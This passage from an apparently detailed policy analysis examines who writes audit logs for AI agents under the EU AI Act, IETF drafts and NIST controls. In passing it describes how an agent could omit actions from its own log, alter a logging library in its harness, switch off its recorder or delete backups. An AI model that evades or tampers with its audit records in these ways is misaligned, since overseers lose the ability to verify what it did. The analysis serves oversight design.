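Both companies must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Some omissions take longer than six months to discover. The unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 were discovered about a year and a half after the first was issued.

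The word "automatically" rules out a log that someone fills in by hand, but not one that the harness writes. It is less clear whether a log counts as automatic when an agent decides which events to include. A regulator could argue that such a system doesn't reliably record the events in Article 12. The provider could answer that the article only requires the system to make recording possible. Zhao and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify who must write the log. It also doesn't mention hash chains or other protection against later changes.

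Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even for these systems, the Act does not specify who writes the log.

Under Article 21, an authority can demand the logs that a provider controls. If the screening agent never logged that it opened an applicant's medical file, the authority receives the same incomplete log as everyone else. Article 74 lets authorities examine a system's source code, where they could look for events that the recorder misses, but only when they need the code to check compliance and other tests and documents have proved insufficient. Even then, the provider's code won't show whether the employer has given the agent another way to access the same files.

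None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

Technical standards could fill in some of the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers logging by AI systems, and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight. A system that follows a European standard is legally presumed to comply only after the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only with the requirements that the standard covers.

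### A proposed IETF group on agent auditing

Engineers have also brought the problem to the IETF, the body that published Certificate Transparency. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a working group that would have defined common formats for agents' audit records and a way to link records from different companies.

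The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to Kühlewind's document history, which gives no reason. The IETF did schedule a session at its July meeting on the protocols that connect agents to each other and to tools.

Work on the proposals has continued without a group. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. The drafts discussed below are individual submissions, so they are not IETF standards and nobody has to follow them.

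### Records from the user, the agent and the service

The main proposal is *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user needs to know which of the three agents was at fault before asking for a refund.

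Under the proposal, the user's software records the request and any approvals. Each agent records what it did and which tasks it passed on, and each service records the requests it received. An identifier travels with the task so that an auditor can match the records.

The service's record is the most useful for finding omissions because it must describe the request as the service observed it, not as the agent reported it. If an agent leaves a second booking out of its own records, the airline's system should still have an entry. This gives every service an agent uses the role that the mail gateway has in the email case.

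The records go to a store that is logically separate from the agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz argue that an agent's records about itself can be useful but can't by themselves give an outsider proof the agent can't deny. They allow two exceptions that weaken the separation.

In the first arrangement, each agent runs its own store and also sends its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. This resembles PeerReview, but the draft doesn't require the receiving agent to reject a request that arrives without a record. The draft acknowledges that this arrangement requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

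In the second, the process that hosts the agent is also its recorder. To address the risk that they collude, the draft offers either an independent recorder or registration of the records with an outside log that issues SCITT receipts, but only the independent recorder helps against selective emission.

The draft also says it doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators that collude across all the roles. No collusion is needed when an agent deletes a file on its operator's own machine, because the operator already runs the agent, the tool and possibly the store.

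### A ban on suppressing records

*The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) assigns log writing to an enforcement component that sits between the agent and whatever the agent acts on. The component must record events automatically, and nobody may suppress, change or delete its records. When a session ends for any reason, the component must store a signed summary before it confirms that the session has closed.

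How well this works depends on where the component runs. At the lowest of three levels, it is a library inside the application. The draft calls this level's resistance to suppression "probabilistic", and an agent that can change its own harness might also be able to change the library. At the middle level, the component is a separate process. At the highest level, it runs in protected hardware and must also register each summary with an outside log before the session closes.

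The component checks its own log after every entry. It must raise an alert if, for example, the agent changed something without first declaring its intention. This check only compares the component's records with one another, so it cannot detect an action that bypassed the component. Sato's draft calls the component the "sole source of audit truth", so there is no second writer whose records could be compared with its log.

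The operator also chooses which sessions and dates an outside auditor may examine, and the resulting package contains every record within that scope. An operator could therefore exclude the session in which its agent deleted the backups without suppressing any records. However, the component logs the scope of each grant, so an auditor who obtained that entry could ask what lay outside it.

### When an agent may record itself

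*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft, bases its rules for who writes the log on five trust levels, which depend mainly on how well others can verify an agent's identity. Agents at the two lowest levels may write their own records. At the three higher levels, an independent component "should" write them. In IETF documents, "should" means that an implementer may depart from the rule for a good reason.

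The first entry of a session should state whether the agent or another component is writing the log. Adding this takes little effort and would let an auditor judge immediately how much weight to give the log. However, it would not show what role the operator plays. Sharif argues that an independent component has no incentive to omit records, but if that component is the operator's own gateway, the operator may have such an incentive.

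For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as a payment or a message. After a crash, it requires a gap marker, which is an entry documenting the gap.

None of this shows that a log is complete. The draft lists eight checks that a validation program must perform, including whether the hashes match, the times are in order and every required field is present. All eight apply only to records that exist, so a log with 40 entries for 41 actions could pass them. An appendix comes closer to a remedy by recommending that two stores be kept, one controlled by a different party, and compared regularly. The comparison could expose a deletion from one store, but it is reconciliation in the sense used here only if the two stores get their entries from different writers.

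Sato and Sharif both present their formats as ways to meet Article 12, but an operator should check those claims against the law. Sato's table cites Article 12(3) for general requirements on traceability and human oversight, although that paragraph covers only remote biometric identification. Sharif's draft gives the old August 2026 date for the high-risk duties and misdescribes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems.

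Two other drafts divide the work differently. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge them. The platform can still omit an event or fail to detect it. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator issues the records and an independent custodian keeps them. The custodian's rules include "sequence completeness", but like the sequence numbers discussed earlier, this can't show that a record is missing if the operator never issued it.

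### Recording decisions and proving their order

A log of actions omits any that the system refused. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (Bradley B, 2026) therefore proposes a signed record of every decision to allow or deny an action. These records would preserve blocked attempts, such as the first version of the email in the earlier example from Nian and colleagues.

The draft also distinguishes showing that two records match from showing which was written first. A permission service and a payment company may have matching records of a 450-dollar refund, but the operator could have written the permission after the payment. Sharif's label for records written in advance doesn't show the order either, because the writer applies the label.

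One solution is for the permission service to create an unpredictable code when it approves the refund, and for the payment company to refuse any refund without that code. The payment then can't have come before the decision, even if the two companies' clocks disagree. Each code must work only once, like the refund receipts described earlier, and must expire so that an agent can't use an approval from months earlier. If a system has no such mechanism, the draft requires its records to include a statement that they show only that the decision and the payment correspond.

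*Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) applies similar caution to instructions that control an agent. If an operator logs that it sent a stop order, the entry doesn't prove that the order arrived or took effect, nor does the lack of a reply prove that it failed to arrive. The draft calls for separate evidence of sending, receipt, enforcement and effect. It also calls for an account of a defined set of instructions, so that missing and unmatched records stay visible.

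A permission service can sign only the decisions it is asked to make. B's draft acknowledges that it "says nothing about systems that never ask".

### Separation of duties in NIST's controls

US federal agencies already have rules about who may control a log. NIST wrote its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, with people in mind, but three of the controls apply readily to agents.

AC-5 requires an organisation to separate duties so that one person can't abuse several powers together. For example, under NIST's guidance, staff who manage access rights shouldn't also manage audit functions. An agent with an administrator account often has both powers. The operator could comply by giving the agent an account that can't change logging settings and leaving those settings to staff who don't run the agent.

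AU-9 requires protecting audit records and the tools that produce them, so it covers an agent that tries to switch off the recorder as well as one that edits entries. Its optional enhancements include storing the log on a separate system and limiting which administrators can manage it. NIST justifies the limit on administrators by saying that privileged users who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or change the records.

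When logging fails, AU-5 requires the organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time and take whatever further action it has specified. A fail-closed enhancement requires a full or partial shutdown, or a reduced mode of operation, unless another logging system is available. NIST doesn't include this enhancement in any of its standard sets of controls, so an agency has to choose to add it.

These controls would make it much harder for an agent to interfere with its log. They do less to stop an operator from deliberately keeping an incomplete log, because another control, AU-2, lets the organisation select which types of event to log.

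### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters reported that deadline on December 3, along with a January 31, 2027 deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

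The new auditors could be as limited in what they may read as METR's reviewers of Anthropic's risk report were, unless the January standards or the auditors' contracts let them search the logs directly. Even with direct access, they would be searching records that the company's own systems wrote.

| Rule | Who writes the record | Could the operator control every writer? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Not specified, but recording must be automatic | Yes |
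| Kühlewind and Birkholz | User, agent and service | Not when the agent uses an outside service |
| Sato | An enforcement component | Yes |
| Sharif | The agent, or preferably a separate component at higher trust levels | Yes |
| Emirdag | The operator, with an independent custodian | Yes, though not the custodian's copy |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Systems that the organisation chooses | Yes |

### Privacy limits on a second record

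An independent record gives another organisation information about the people an agent deals with. For the job-screening agent, a full second log could contain every applicant's CV. EU data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs, and in many cases it lets people have their data erased.

Sharif proposes banning raw inputs and outputs from the log and storing only their hashes. This protects privacy but makes the log a less faithful record. An auditor could see that the agent called a file-reading tool but not which file it read, unless the operator had kept the original request elsewhere and handed it over.

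Hashes also don't fully hide the data. Someone who knows roughly what the data looks like can hash guesses until one matches, even though the draft states that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the data. If the only unknown part of an entry is a nine-digit customer number, an ordinary computer can hash all billion possibilities within minutes. A keyed hash prevents this guessing by anyone who lacks the secret key needed to compute it.

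Under Sharif's draft, an operator that has to erase an entry replaces it with a "tombstone" that records the entry's number, time and hash, and the reason for deletion. Keeping the hash lets the rest of the chain still verify, and the tombstone shows an auditor that an entry was deleted. But an operator could claim a privacy request to remove an incriminating entry, and the auditor can't use the old hash to check the tombstone's remaining details, because the content that was hashed is gone. A copy of the erasure request, held by someone other than the operator, would make the claim easier to check.

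The conflict is smaller if the second record only has to reveal missing entries. In the email case, the gateway could give the auditor the time of each email, a keyed hash of the recipient's address and the hash of the attachment. The auditor could match these against the agent's log and ask for the contents only when an email had no match. This list could also be kept longer than the contents, which would help with omissions that are discovered after six months.

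Even if the list is short, registering a hash with an outside log reveals when an interaction took place, as Kühlewind and Birkholz point out. The identifier that links an agent's records across services also lets those services track the agent's user. If someone's agent contacts a clinic and then an insurer, the shared identifier could link the two interactions.

They suggest using a different identifier for each service where no one needs to link the records, or encrypting a shared identifier so that only a chosen auditor can read it. With separate identifiers, an auditor needs a list showing which ones belong to the same agent. If the operator holds the only copy, it could leave a service off the list, and the auditor would miss that service's records. With an encrypted shared identifier, the auditor can collect the services' records and link them without the operator's help.
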